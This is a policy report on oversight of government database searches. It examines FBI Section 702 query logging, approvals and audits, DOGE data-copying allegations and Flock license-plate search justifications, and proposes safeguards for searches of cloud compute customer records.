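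The gap also weakens the evidence that the 2024 reforms worked. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported that noncompliant queries fell substantially in the year after RISAA, and that most of those remaining came from typing mistakes and other administrative errors. But the filter was running for much of that year. The inspector general's staff did not check individual queries themselves and relied on the findings of NSD, which could not audit searches that had left no record. The inspector general also warned that the figures were approximate, partly because later court rulings might change which FBI actions counted as violations. Compliance in ordinary searches may well have improved, but the figures do not cover every way of searching.

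The public learned of the tool from the court's opinion of 18 March 2025. ODNI (2025) released the opinion on 12 September that year, more than a year after the Justice Department discovered the problem.

The Brennan Center, relying on press reports about a later ruling, says that after one tool was shut down, the FBI used a similar filter, this time apparently with the Justice Department's agreement. The center therefore regards the official count of queries for 2025 as incomplete too.

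### The ruling of March 2026

The FISC renewed its approval of the Section 702 program on 17 March 2026 but objected to filter tools at several agencies. According to press accounts, the agencies include the FBI, the NSA and the CIA. The opinion is classified. The renewal became public through press reports, starting with one in The New York Times on 9 April (The American Prospect, 2026).

The Times reported that the judge had ordered the agencies to re-engineer the tools. In the court's view, narrowing the results for a foreign target down to one American's messages effectively turns the search into a U.S. person query, which is subject to stricter rules. Nextgov/FCW, a news site that covers government technology, could not confirm those details but obtained unclassified talking points consistent with them. According to the talking points, the court found that the government's "proposed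 approach" to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies", and the administration had until 16 April to appeal or correct the problem.

The administration chose to appeal, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026), which relied on one anonymous source and credited the Times with the first report. The appeal would go to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which also works largely in secret. No decision seems to have become public since, so it is unclear whether the agencies have rebuilt their filters, switched them off or kept using them during the appeal.

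Members of Congress who can read the ruling disagree with the administration about how urgently the public needs it. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the Intelligence Committee's longest-serving member, prompted the committee's two leaders to request its publication. Their letter, which Wyden's office printed in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, confirms that the Justice Department gave Congress a classified opinion and order of that date. The administration let the leaders' 15 May deadline pass. In a letter to colleagues on 3 June, Wyden (2026) said that the opinion describes "serious abuses" that affect Americans' rights and that a classified summary was available in the Senate's secure offices.

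Wyden is a longstanding critic of the program, and "serious abuses" might mean deliberate spying or only a large number of searches that skipped the required steps. The published accounts of the ruling support the second reading but don't rule out the first.

The administration has since also missed the legal deadline for publishing the opinion. The 180 days allowed ran out on 13 September, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026). The previous year's opinion had come out with two days to spare. EPIC requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 October and sued for it on 24 November. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports, citing the complaint, that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence agreed on 15 October to handle the request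 quickly and then ignored two emails about its progress. The opinion was still secret on 28 November, while Congress was deciding whether to bring Section 702 back.

### Is a filter a search?

The government's legal argument about the filters is still secret, but there is a simple case for treating them as harmless. The FBI may read everything a foreign target sends or receives without running a U.S. person query, so an analyst could scroll through all 4,000 of the arms dealer's messages and read the twelve from the American supplier along the way. Filtering for those twelve saves time and arguably protects privacy, because the analyst no longer has to look at messages from hundreds of other people. By this reasoning, it would be odd to require a supervisor's approval for a step that reduces how much the analyst reads.

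On the other side, nobody reads 4,000 messages to find twelve without a strong reason. That labor is itself a protection, and the filter removes it. Choosing a name from the menu also shows that the analyst is now interested in that American. The query rules exist for this situation, because the American was never a lawful target.

The court's position, as the press describes it, is more convincing for filters that single out a person than for those that show only last week's messages or only messages in Arabic, since an analyst who uses the latter has not picked anybody. When the Justice Department assessed the 2024 tool, it relied on the technical difference between hiding some of the results on a screen and sending a new request to the database. That difference is a weak test of privacy, because the user sees the same twelve messages either way and probably cannot tell which the software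 has done.

Few companies rent very large amounts of computing power, so a combination of ordinary filters can easily identify one. An official who asks for customers in Norway with more than 5,000 chips may get a single result. A rule that covers only filters naming a person would miss such searches. The log should therefore include every filter and the number of records left after applying it, so that auditors can look for searches that ended with one or two companies.

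An agency can log filters without first deciding whether they need approval. Logging is inexpensive and takes none of the user's time. Approval takes the time of two people, so an agency might reasonably save it for searches on a named customer. The FBI mistakenly treated the two questions as one, so uses of a tool that its staff did not regard as a query were neither logged nor subject to approval.

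### Copies of the data

Even a perfect log covers only the system it belongs to. If an employee copies a database to another computer, the original log may show one large export but none of the thousands of searches that people later run on the copy.

In August 2025, Charles Borges, then chief data officer of the Social Security Administration, sent a whistleblower disclosure to Congress and to the federal office that handles such complaints. He said that officials who belonged to or had ties to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had created a live copy of the agency's master file on Social Security numbers. The file contains the names, birth details and other personal information of more than 300 million people. Borges alleged that the copy was in a cloud environment without independent security controls, and that the agency had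 no proper means of tracking who used it.

The agency replied that the data was in a long-established environment, walled off from the internet, where senior career officials had administrative access and its security team monitored activity. It said it knew of no compromise. The agency was denying that the copy was unsafe more than that it existed. In a July 2025 memo attached to the disclosure, the agency's chief information officer accepted the project's risks because of the business need.

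Borges complained that the agency would have trouble finding out whether anyone had stolen or misused the copy. He did not claim to know that anyone had, and the 2025 documents do not show that anyone did.

A separate episode has since shown that the worry was realistic. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected earlier statements to a federal court in Maryland, where labor unions were suing over DOGE's access to Social Security data. It said members of the DOGE team had shared data in March 2025 through an outside company's server that the Social Security Administration had not approved for its data. The agency could not determine exactly what they had shared or whether it was still on the server. The filing establishes that DOGE staff moved Social Security data to a place the agency's own records did not cover. It does not prove Borges's allegations, which concerned a different copy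 of the data.

The best protection is to make large exports rare and difficult. A system of compute customer records could limit how many files one user can download in a day and require a second person to approve any download above that limit. If an agency has a good reason to copy the records, for research or as a backup, the copy needs its own query log from the first day.

### Administrators and disabled logging

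Every database has administrators who can read it without using the search screen that ordinary staff use. They need this access to repair faults and move data. If the query log records only searches made through that screen, it will not include what administrators read directly. In many systems, administrators can also turn off logging or delete the log.

Daniel Berulis, who worked on computer security at the National Labor Relations Board, alleged in April 2025 that DOGE staff had arrived there in early March and obtained accounts with almost unlimited power to read, copy and change data. The board investigates disputes between employers and unions, and its case files include confidential business information and the names of workers who have complained. According to his disclosure, managers told the technical staff not to keep the usual records of the DOGE accounts, and rejected a suggestion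 to use more limited accounts whose activity the system would log.

Berulis then noticed that someone had turned off monitoring tools and that some logs were missing. He also saw a spike of roughly 10 gigabytes in the data leaving the system that held the case files. He could not say which files the traffic contained or who had sent it.

The board denied the central claim. Its spokesman said DOGE had neither asked for nor received access to the board's systems, and that an internal inquiry into Berulis's concerns had found no breach. The day after the allegations became public, the board told staff that two DOGE representatives would be assigned to the agency. That shows DOGE was interested in the board by mid-April, but it doesn't show what happened in March.

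The evidence made public in 2025 did not settle the dispute. Berulis had screenshots and traffic figures that are consistent with someone copying the case files but might have another explanation. A complete log would have supported either Berulis or the board within hours. If someone did disable the logging, the board lost its best means of proving its denial.

An agency can make such a dispute less likely by recording access in the database itself as well as on the search screen. The database then logs every record that leaves storage, whether the request came from an ordinary user, an administrator or a forgotten tool. Auditors can compare these entries with the query log. If the database released 9,000 customer files in a month and the query log accounts for 400, they know that something else is reading the files. This comparison would probably have exposed the FBI's filter much sooner.

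The second record helps only if the database administrators cannot alter it. The system should immediately send each entry to a separate machine run by other people, ideally in another office, and alert them if entries stop arriving. Cryptographic methods can further protect against tampering. Administrators will sometimes need to pause logging for maintenance, but a pause should require two people and leave its own entry.

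### Transfers to other agencies

An agency can also share records with another agency, whose staff then search them under their own rules. According to the January 2026 court filing, for example, a member of the DOGE team emailed an encrypted file to officials at the Department of Homeland Security in March 2025. The Social Security Administration believes the file held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people but has been unable to open it to confirm this. The agency knows from the email who received the file but has no means of knowing what they did with it.

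Many agencies would ask Commerce for compute customer records. Intelligence agencies would want to trace hackers, prosecutors would want evidence, and tax officials might want to look at a company's spending. An executive order of March 2025 on "information silos" also tells agencies to share unclassified records with each other, as far as the law allows, to find waste and fraud. Customer files from cloud providers would mostly be unclassified.

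An agency that shares the records should log the recipient, the purpose, the legal authority and the exact files. Auditors can then review the transfer, but the log won't show what the recipient does with the records afterward. Commerce could instead let other agencies search its system through their own accounts, so that every search goes into one log. Some agencies would object, since Commerce's staff could then see what they were investigating. Hiding the search terms from Commerce and showing them only to an outside auditor would partly address this. If a transfer is unavoidable, the transfer agreement should require the recipient to log its own queries, forbid it to pass the records on, and set a date for deleting them.

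### Purchased data

Finally, officials may be able to buy similar information. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids a cloud company from volunteering a customer's records to the government, except in cases such as emergencies. But it allows the company to give them to other private businesses, which can often sell them to anyone. In April 2026, about 50 House Democrats asked their leaders to close this route for intelligence agencies as part of any renewal of Section 702.

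Resellers, payment companies and firms that collect internet traffic records are more likely to sell data about compute customers than the large cloud providers, which have good commercial reasons not to sell their customer lists. Traffic records show which network addresses exchanged data, when and roughly how much. They could reveal that a company's engineers connect to a particular data center every day. U.S. military agencies have bought such records. A buyer might learn enough to guess that a large project was under way, but would not get the detailed usage figures in a compute customer record.

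Buying data avoids most of the checks on a legal demand, because neither the cloud provider nor a judge knows about the purchase. The agency may still be able to log its searches of that data. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden that it bought location data from phones and kept the American data separate. Staff needed special permission to search the American data, and had searched it five times in two and a half years. The agency could give that number only because it had recorded those searches. A rule on compute customer records could require the same record-keeping by covering any information about who rents computing power, however the government obtained it.

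## Written reasons and approval before a search

An audit can show that an official had no good reason to look at a record, but only after the official has read it. A written reason and another person's approval are safeguards that apply before the search. The FBI now requires both before anyone searches Section 702 data for information about an American.

### The steps of a search

Suppose an FBI analyst reads an intercepted email in which a foreign intelligence officer describes meeting an American engineer. The analyst wants to search the rest of the Section 702 data for the engineer's email address. Under the procedure that the DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes, the analyst must:

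1. fill in an approval form, including any limits on the search such as a date range, and get an FBI attorney to approve it
2. opt in to Section 702 data, which the search system otherwise leaves out
3. label the address as a U.S. person's, a presumed U.S. person's or neither
4. state whether the engineer belongs to a sensitive category, such as politicians or journalists
5. write down the facts that make the search likely to find foreign intelligence
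6. enter the attorney's name and the date of the approval

The approval lasts at most 180 days. In an emergency, the analyst can skip the approval but must still write the reason. NSD found three searches in which users relied on this exception but wrote too little about their reasons.

Searches for elected officials, political appointees, candidates, journalists, and news or political organizations also need approval from a senior attorney and the FBI's deputy director. For religious organizations and their leaders, an attorney's approval is enough. If the FBI searches for a member of Congress, it must promptly tell that member and the congressional leadership, unless the director decides that doing so would impede an investigation.

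The rule that only attorneys may approve these searches is partly the FBI's own choice. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy* lists attorney approval among the act's requirements, but the act also lets a supervisor approve an ordinary U.S. person query. Several FBI witnesses wanted trained supervisors to share the work. Dan Bongino, then deputy director, decided against it in 2025, though the FBI said it might reconsider. The inspector general advised the FBI to assess the risks first and consider a small trial.

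The approval form is separate from the search system, so after getting approval, the user retypes the search term and can misspell it or forget a limit that the attorney approved. In the year after RISAA, these two mistakes accounted for most of the U.S. person queries that failed the query standard. In another case, a user wrote on the form that seven searches concerned the media. The attorney approved them without reminding the user to ask the deputy director, and the user then ran them without marking them as sensitive. Software that ran exactly what the form described, and only after the required people had signed it, would prevent most of these mistakes. Witnesses suggested building the forms into the FBI's main system, but it is too old to support them.

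### Menus and free text

In 2021, the FBI replaced its menu of reasons for a search with a free-text field. One option on the menu was that the person was the subject of an investigation. That could be true of someone suspected of tax fraud with no foreign connection, so an auditor couldn't tell from that choice whether the search met the standard.

Flock Safety, whose cameras read the license plates of passing cars, has recently taken the opposite approach. Police across the United States search its database, and for years most of them typed a reason into an open text box. Records requests and reporting have made many of the logs public, and they show what officers write when few people check.

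Some written reasons reveal too much about the person being searched for. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched cameras nationwide for a woman and given the reason "had an abortion, search for female". Garcia and Krishnamoorthi (2025), two House Democrats, cited the case in a letter to Flock that August. The entry was specific enough for reporters to notice the search and ask about it, but it also put the woman's medical history in a log. An auditor still could not tell from it whether the officer feared for her safety or suspected a crime.

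Some reasons reveal almost nothing. Senator Ron Wyden told Flock in 2025 that in six months of search records, more than 14 percent of the reasons were just the word "investigation" with no case number. TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* reported in September 2026 that officers had also entered "LMAO" and "idk". Agencies get entries like these because the software accepts any text and no supervisor rejects it, so the reason field doesn't document why officers searched.

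Flock's early attempts to fix the problem went badly. In June 2025 it introduced a filter to block searches whose stated purpose was illegal in a particular state, such as abortion-related searches in Illinois. The ACLU of South Dakota says officers soon found they could get past it by typing "investigation" or "hehehe". Flock had also let police departments require a case number from their own staff, but staff under that setting no longer had to give any reason when they searched other departments' data. Flock told Wyden's office in August 2025 that it had removed the option.

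According to TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason*, by September 2026 Flock had replaced the text box with a menu based on the FBI's categories for reporting crime. By the end of the year, officers will also need a case number, except in emergencies. Fortune (2026) reported that by 1 January all police customers must adopt a tool that flags unusual searches. Flock said the tool would lock out a flagged user until the department had reviewed the searches, though it was still developing that feature in September.

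Menus let auditors count and compare the answers, and they keep people from entering jokes or a stranger's medical history. The case number should help more, because auditors can compare the search with the case file. But an officer who wants to track a former partner can choose "stolen vehicle" as easily as type it, and can enter the number of a real but unrelated case.

Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry into Flock in August 2026, cited reports that a Milwaukee officer had searched his partner's license plate more than 100 times, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley opens investigation into ‘unprecedented’ scale of Flock surveillance*. An auditor could notice that pattern even if every search had a plausible reason. Flock says its detection tool, introduced in April 2026, has found several cases of misuse, some of which led to arrests. The company has no overall count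 of confirmed misuse because it leaves each police department to judge its own staff.

Written reasons can also help people outside an agency examine its searches. Have I Been Flocked?, a website built on released logs, lets anyone check whether a license plate appears in about 243 million known searches. It also uses the stated reasons to find searches connected with protests, journalists or immigration enforcement. It can't identify such searches when officers gave only "investigation" as the reason.

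A system for searching compute customer records could have officials choose the type of case from a menu, enter a case number, and write a sentence or two of facts about the company. The type of case would not be enough by itself, because "export controls" would fit nearly every search by some officials. The software could reject an empty answer, but only a person can tell whether the facts justify the search.

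### Writing the reason first

Until September 2023, an FBI user could run a U.S. person query and write the reason afterward, as long as they wrote it before reading the Section 702 content. This saved time when a query returned nothing, but it also let users search on a hunch and think about the justification only if the query returned something.

NSD found several users who had used workarounds to read the content without writing a reason. The FBI closed those gaps by requiring users to write the reason before the search, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. A reason written in advance is also better evidence, because someone who already knows that a search found messages to a foreign spy can easily believe they expected to find them.

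Other searches still need no written reason, and users may have forgotten why they ran them by the time auditors ask, weeks or months later. Some witnesses wanted written reasons for every search, while others thought this would burden people who run dozens or hundreds. At least one medium-sized field office has required both a reason and an attorney's approval for all Section 702 searches since June 2023. Witnesses there said the attorneys could handle the work, and that agents liked the "top cover" if someone later questioned a search. One office's experience may not apply to the busiest offices, but it suggests that the burden is sometimes smaller than people expect.

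### Which reforms worked

Congress asked the inspector general to identify the reforms that had improved the FBI's compliance. Some of the answers are firmer than others, and several rest mainly on NSD's opinion.

| Reform | Start | Inspector general's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving Section 702 data out of searches by default | June to August 2021 | Had a "major impact" |
| Attorney approval for batch queries | June 2021, extended in September 2023 | Improved compliance, according to NSD |
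| Reasons in the user's own words | Fall 2021 | Probably contributed |
| New guidance and annual training | November 2021 to 2022 | Probably contributed |
| Special approval for sensitive searches | March 2022 | Probably helped |
| Escalating penalties | June 2023 | Probably helped, by an unknown amount |
| Compliance meetings for field office leaders | October 2023 | Effect unclear |
| Approval for every U.S. person query | April 2024 | Probably helped, according to NSD |
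| Ban on most searches only for evidence of a crime | April 2024 | Nearly ended this type of violation, according to NSD |

The inspector general did not try to measure each reform's effect, because the FBI had introduced so many within a few years. Four began between June and November 2021. The share of reviewed queries that did not meet the standard fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022, but any of the four reforms could have caused much of that drop.

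The FBI's own auditors came closest to a before-and-after test. They found that 82 percent of sampled queries from April 2020 to March 2021 met the standard, compared with 96 percent from July 2021 to March 2022. They designed the second audit to test three changes together: the new default, batch approval and training. The result is good evidence that the changes helped as a group, but it can't show which one helped most.

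The case for the new default is the strongest because it is clear how it worked. It stopped most people from searching intercepted messages by accident. Queries then fell sharply, and the FISC saw no other apparent explanation, although the FBI had introduced batch approval at about the same time.

NSD found tens of thousands of noncompliant batch queries from 2019 to 2021, but only two that failed the standard after the FBI began requiring approval for every batch in September 2023. However, staff had nearly stopped using the batch query tool. Attorneys approved 51 batches from March to May 2022 and only 29 in the 21 months from September 2023 to May 2025. Approval may have improved the remaining batches, discouraged people from proposing bad ones, or made the tool too much trouble to use.

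The same uncertainty affects the 2024 approval rule. The share of proper searches could rise because people drop weaker searches to avoid filling in a form, even if attorneys never reject a request. That would still protect privacy, but it is a different effect from attorneys catching mistakes. A record of rejected requests would help distinguish the two effects.

For the most sensitive searches, the FBI tracks only the requests it approves, so it could not give the inspector general examples of refusals. Paul Abbate, deputy director until January 2025, told the inspector general that he had refused several requests, either because of how they would look or because a less intrusive method was available. Another witness remembered two or three refusals.

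The inspector general recommended recording every request and its outcome. The FBI declined, saying this would take resources "without providing any further privacy protection benefits". The inspector general replied that a spreadsheet in the deputy director's office would be enough. The inspector general has the better argument, because an auditor could use a record of refusals to check whether the deputy director treats requests about each party's politicians alike.

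RISAA bars political appointees from approving sensitive or batch searches. The FBI says its director is its only political appointee. Bongino had not been a career FBI employee, but he could approve these searches because the FBI had appointed him to a career position. The ban therefore depends on how the government classifies a job, and gives little assurance that the person in it is politically neutral.

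### Penalties for misuse

The FBI introduced its accountability procedures in June 2023, after members of Congress asked what had happened to employees who broke the rules. FBI lawyers investigate each noncompliant query and let the employee explain. A senior official then decides whether the employee was negligent. Since July 2024, people who approve improper searches can also face consequences.

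After a first finding of negligence, the employee loses access to FISA data until they retake the training and receive individual counseling from an attorney. After a second finding within 24 months, the employee must also observe an NSD review session, and an attorney must approve all their queries for two weeks to a year. After a third, a senior official decides whether the employee should ever regain access. Cases of suspected recklessness or intent go to the FBI's Inspection Division, which handles discipline.

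By 18 November 2024, the FBI had adjudicated more than 800 matters and found negligence in six. In five of these, the employees had not thought properly about the query standard, and some had run searches that their training specifically described as unlikely to meet it. In the sixth, an employee had labeled an American as a foreigner to avoid writing a reason. The FBI had also referred one employee to the Inspection Division to find out whether that person had deliberately avoided seeking approval for searches on journalists.

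Fewer than 1% of matters ended in a finding of negligence, which is plausible if most of the mistakes were typing errors, as the FBI reported. But the FBI also excused some people who had made an error of judgment by searching for an American without enough evidence of a link to a foreign power. The FBI decides these cases itself, and the published account is not detailed enough for outsiders to tell whether the FBI was too lenient.

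The process was also slow, partly because the FBI applied it to queries from before June 2023 that came to light afterward. Some employees waited months for a decision. The FBI has since created a faster route for people with three or fewer violations, all caused by typing errors.

### Searches that staff no longer run

FBI and NSD witnesses worried that the reforms had gone too far. U.S. person queries fell by more than 90 percent in the year to November 2024, and several witnesses feared that staff were missing signs of real threats.

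They suggested three causes. The first was paperwork, since each search on an American needs a written justification and a lengthy approval form. The second was "audit fatigue", because NSD and the FBI's own auditors both review every such search and may each ask the user about it. The third was fear of discipline, which some employees called "FISA jail". Many searches also find nothing, so a user may decide that even a proper one isn't worth the effort.

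These explanations are reasonable, but the evidence for them is secondhand. Witnesses who ran queries told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they had heard from colleagues about people avoiding queries, but none said they did so themselves. People may be reluctant to tell an inspector that they are neglecting useful searches. The FBI, NSD and the inspector general have not analyzed the causes of the decline.

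Much of the earlier decline probably did no harm, because the searches that stopped were ones that nobody had meant to run or that broke the rules. The later decline is harder to interpret. Someone could study it by sampling finished investigations and checking whether a lawful search that nobody ran would have helped. If such searches would regularly have produced important leads, the FBI would have good reason to simplify the forms.

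A practice system in which new staff could make mistakes without breaking the law could reduce their fear of making mistakes without weakening the rules. Almost every witness wanted one. FBI auditors had also developed a tool that rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk, and planned to launch it in August 2025. Some witnesses thought the tool might discourage searches further, since a cautious employee could drop a legitimate search after seeing a high rating.

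### A judge's approval

An FBI attorney works for the agency that wants the search. An attorney who accepted the FBI's reading of the standard in 2019 would probably have approved that year's search for about 16,000 people. Attorney approval seems to work better now that the FBI and NSD largely agree on the standard, but it could fail again if they stop agreeing.

Reformers therefore want a judge to decide. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants Congress to add a warrant requirement or let the law lapse (Guariglia, 2026, *The 702 Ultimatum*). On 12 November 2026, the foundation and more than 25 other groups asked Congress to require a warrant or other court order before agencies search for Americans' private communications, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Later that month, Sledge reported that Wyden had never felt so close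 to real reform.

One court ruling supports them. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes how it came about. In September 2011, authorities arrested Hasbajrami, a U.S. permanent resident, as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. The government revealed only afterward that some of its evidence came from earlier Section 702 surveillance. The trial court let him withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence, so he pleaded guilty again and appealed.

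The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the government could collect emails between an American and a foreign target without a warrant. But it said that searching the stored emails for that American was a separate event that had to be reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. It compared this to searching a lawfully seized phone, which generally requires a warrant. The court didn't know enough about the searches in this case to judge whether they were reasonable, so it sent the case back.

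In February 2025 the trial court ruled that such a search normally requires a warrant. The government argued that searches for foreign intelligence were exempt. The judge answered that this exemption applied only if getting a warrant would have hindered the government, and the government had not explained how it would. The searches had taken place over many months, with no emergency. The judge still denied Hasbajrami's request to exclude the evidence, because the agents had followed court-approved procedures in good faith.

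No court had reached that conclusion before, and the FISC held in 2024 that the existing procedures satisfy the Fourth Amendment without a warrant. The case went back to the Second Circuit, where the appeal was still pending in March 2026. Even if Hasbajrami wins, the FISC could keep approving searches without warrants, according to the Congressional Research Service. But trial courts in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, could exclude evidence from those searches.

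The government's main objections concern speed and probable cause. FBI Director Kash Patel told senators at his confirmation hearing that requiring a warrant to search the data "in real time" would be incompatible with protecting Americans. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence says agencies often search for an American as the first step in assessing a threat, when they may not yet have probable cause. The government also stresses the program's value. More than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 information, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). But that figure measures what the program collects from foreign targets, not how much of the information agencies found by searching for Americans.

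An exception for emergencies would answer much of the objection about speed. FBI staff already wait for an attorney's approval, and some requests to the deputy director have taken weeks or months. The number of searches is a weaker objection than when the FBI ran millions a year. It ran about 7,400 in 2025, or roughly 20 a day, which would be a lot of work for judges but no longer an impossible amount. If investigators needed a warrant only to read the results, the many searches that find nothing would not need a judge's review.

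The objection about probable cause is harder to answer. The FBI may want to search for information about an American company because foreign hackers are attacking it. There is no reason to suspect the company of a crime, and an investigator may not know enough to persuade a judge that the search will find evidence of one. Congress could exempt searches that the person or company has agreed to, but asking for consent would sometimes expose an investigation.

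Three bills introduced in the outgoing Congress, S. 3893, S. 4082 and H.R. 7901, would require a warrant for access to Americans' information. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that these requirements would not protect foreigners. A similar rule for compute customer records would not cover the foreign customers whom Commerce most wants to identify, so searches for them would still depend on approval inside the agency.

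## Auditing the log by sample and in full

When an agency approves its own searches, a later audit may be the only chance for an outsider to notice a bad one. The FBI's outside auditor is NSD, the Justice Department division that also represents the government before the FISC. After RISAA became law in April 2024, NSD began reading the log entry for every FBI search labeled as a U.S. person query, while continuing to sample the rest. Its results suggest that the FBI now mostly follows the rules, but NSD could still have missed a small number of serious abuses.

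### How NSD audits a query

Suppose an FBI analyst has searched Section 702 data for an American engineer's email address. Each week the FBI sends NSD logs of the queries its staff ran in the two systems that hold this data. NSD reviews them in a tracker it shares with the FBI, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency. An NSD lawyer decides whether the facts in the analyst's written reason meet the query standard and checks that the analyst got approval before searching.

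If the entry doesn't settle the matter, NSD often turns to the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing, which reviews the same searches and collects the approval forms. If NSD still has doubts, it emails the analyst or the chief lawyer of the analyst's field office. It might ask how the analyst knew the address belonged to the engineer.

When NSD concludes that a search broke a rule, it consults the FBI's national security lawyers and then notifies the FISC in writing. The Justice Department also includes the violation in its twice-yearly reports to Congress. The government reports even typing errors to both the court and Congress, according to its booklet *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*. RISAA allowed 180 days for each audit, but the weekly routine should let NSD raise most problems while the analyst still remembers the search.

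NSD checks searches less often when they are labeled as not involving a U.S. person. It picks a field office and examines 60 to 90 days of the office's queries. Because users don't have to write a reason for these searches, NSD sends them questionnaires and interviews them and their supervisors. It then gives the head of the office a written report. NSD told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that it planned to review the four largest offices every other year and the others every three or four years, though it might change those plans if it ran short of staff.

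NSD's lawyers cannot log in to the FBI's systems, so they depend on the FBI to produce the logs and can't run a test search to see whether it leaves an entry. They sometimes watch FBI staff at work during field office reviews, and in one such review in August 2024 they found the unlogged filter tool, which had been in the system since 2014. An auditor with a read-only account and permission to run test searches might have found it years earlier. Anyone who audits searches of compute customer records should have both.

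### The results since April 2024

The inspector general published the results of three NSD reviews for the year after RISAA.

| Queries NSD reviewed | Number | Noncompliant | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those labeled as U.S. person queries, April 2024 to April 2025 | 9,089 | 127 | 98.6% |
| Random sample of other queries across the FBI, May and June 2024 | 498 | 4 | 99.2% |
| Other queries at 18 field offices and one headquarters division, April 2024 to January 2025 | 10,667 | 149 | 98.6% |

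Of the 127 noncompliant U.S. person queries, 68 failed the query standard. In 37 of those, the user had mistyped the search term. NSD counts this as a failure of the standard because the user has no facts to justify searching for the misspelled name or number. Another 13 queries were too broad, nearly all because the user forgot to apply a limit that an attorney had approved.

In the remaining 18, the user didn't have enough facts to justify the search. Most of these users could not show that the search term belonged to the subject of an investigation, or could not connect that subject to a foreign power. The FBI's worst violations before 2022 involved this kind of error, which now occurs in about one U.S. person query in 500.

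The other 59 noncompliant queries met the standard but broke a procedural rule. Users ran 49 of them without the required approval, including 23 in the first two months after that rule took effect. That pattern fits people getting used to a new rule better than people ignoring it.

Among the other queries, the most worrying mistakes were undermarks, which let a user search for an American without the extra safeguards. NSD found two in the random sample and 64 in the office reviews. One user who relied on outdated guidance made 37 of the 66. Of the 149 noncompliant queries in the office reviews, 43 came from another user who was looking for junk mail to mark as unimportant. The FISC has since approved an exception for such searches.

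A newer official fact sheet, *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), gives a compliance rate of 98.9 percent for U.S. person queries. The sheet, dated 25 March 2026, describes the period only as "Post-RISAA", which presumably means from April 2024 to some point before that date. If so, the new rate includes the year that the inspector general studied. Without an end date or the number of queries, readers can't work out how much the FBI improved in the second year.

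Comparisons with the years before RISAA are also difficult because NSD used to calculate its rates from 20 to 30 field offices a year, so the results depended on which offices it chose and who worked there. From December 2023 to May 2024, 5.29 percent of the queries it reviewed were noncompliant, largely because one analyst had misunderstood the rules. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff point out that the figure would have been 1.61 percent without that analyst. Small changes from one year to the next therefore mean little, although the improvement since 2021 is too large for chance to explain.

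### What the rates leave out

The compliance rates cover only searches that left a log entry, so they omit uses of the filter tool before 2025. NSD thought most of those searches would have met the query standard, because each narrowed an earlier search that also had to meet it. But those that singled out an American probably broke the approval rule, and counting them might have made the rate much lower.

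The full review also covers only the queries that users labeled correctly. If an analyst marks an American's phone number as foreign, the search goes into the larger pool that NSD only samples. NSD found such mislabeling in about 0.6 percent of the queries it checked there. At that rate, every 100,000 queries in the pool would include about 600 unrecognized searches for Americans. The estimate is rough because most of the checked queries came from selected offices and one user made more than half of the mistakes. Without that user, the figure would be about 260.

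A compliance rate also gives a typing error the same weight as a search on a political opponent. If an agent had run one of the 9,089 queries to find a senator's private messages and embarrass the senator, that query would have lowered the rate by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Auditors should publish the number of violations of each type, as the inspector general did, and describe any deliberate misuse separately.

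Finally, the rates depend on NSD's ability to recognize a bad search. Its lawyers can ask questions, but they start from the reason the user wrote. A user who invents a plausible reason and cites a real case could deceive them, and neither the log nor the rate would show it.

Outsiders have little opportunity to check the auditors' decisions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sued for records of audits of the FBI's Section 702 queries. The FBI (2026) told the institute in April 2026 that it had finished reviewing the records and was withholding some information under legal exemptions.

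### How many queries an auditor has to read

An auditor can measure common mistakes with little effort by reading a random sample of queries, but this is a poor way to find rare abuse. If a fraction *p* of all queries is abusive and the auditor reads *n* queries at random, the chance of finding at least one abusive query is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose 1 query in 1,000 is abusive. The chance that all 498 queries in a sample the size of NSD's are clean is 0.999<sup>498</sup>, or about 61 percent, so the auditor has only about a 39 percent chance of seeing at least one abusive query. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the auditor would have to read about 2,995 queries.

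The same 498 queries are more useful for measuring ordinary errors. NSD found four violations among them, which is consistent with a true rate between about 0.2 and 2 percent and rules out a rate near 10 percent.

These calculations assume that the auditor recognizes every abusive query. If a good cover story fools the auditor half the time, the chance of finding one in the sample of 498 falls from 39 to 22 percent. The auditor can raise that chance by reading more queries or by checking each one more carefully, for instance by opening the case file.

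They also assume that every query has the same chance of selection, which was not true of the old office reviews. NSD generally looked at 90 days of queries and reached some small offices only once every four years, so a search at one of those offices had about a 6 percent chance of falling in a period NSD examined. Staff who knew the schedule could also have behaved better when they expected a review, although they could not have changed searches they had already run.

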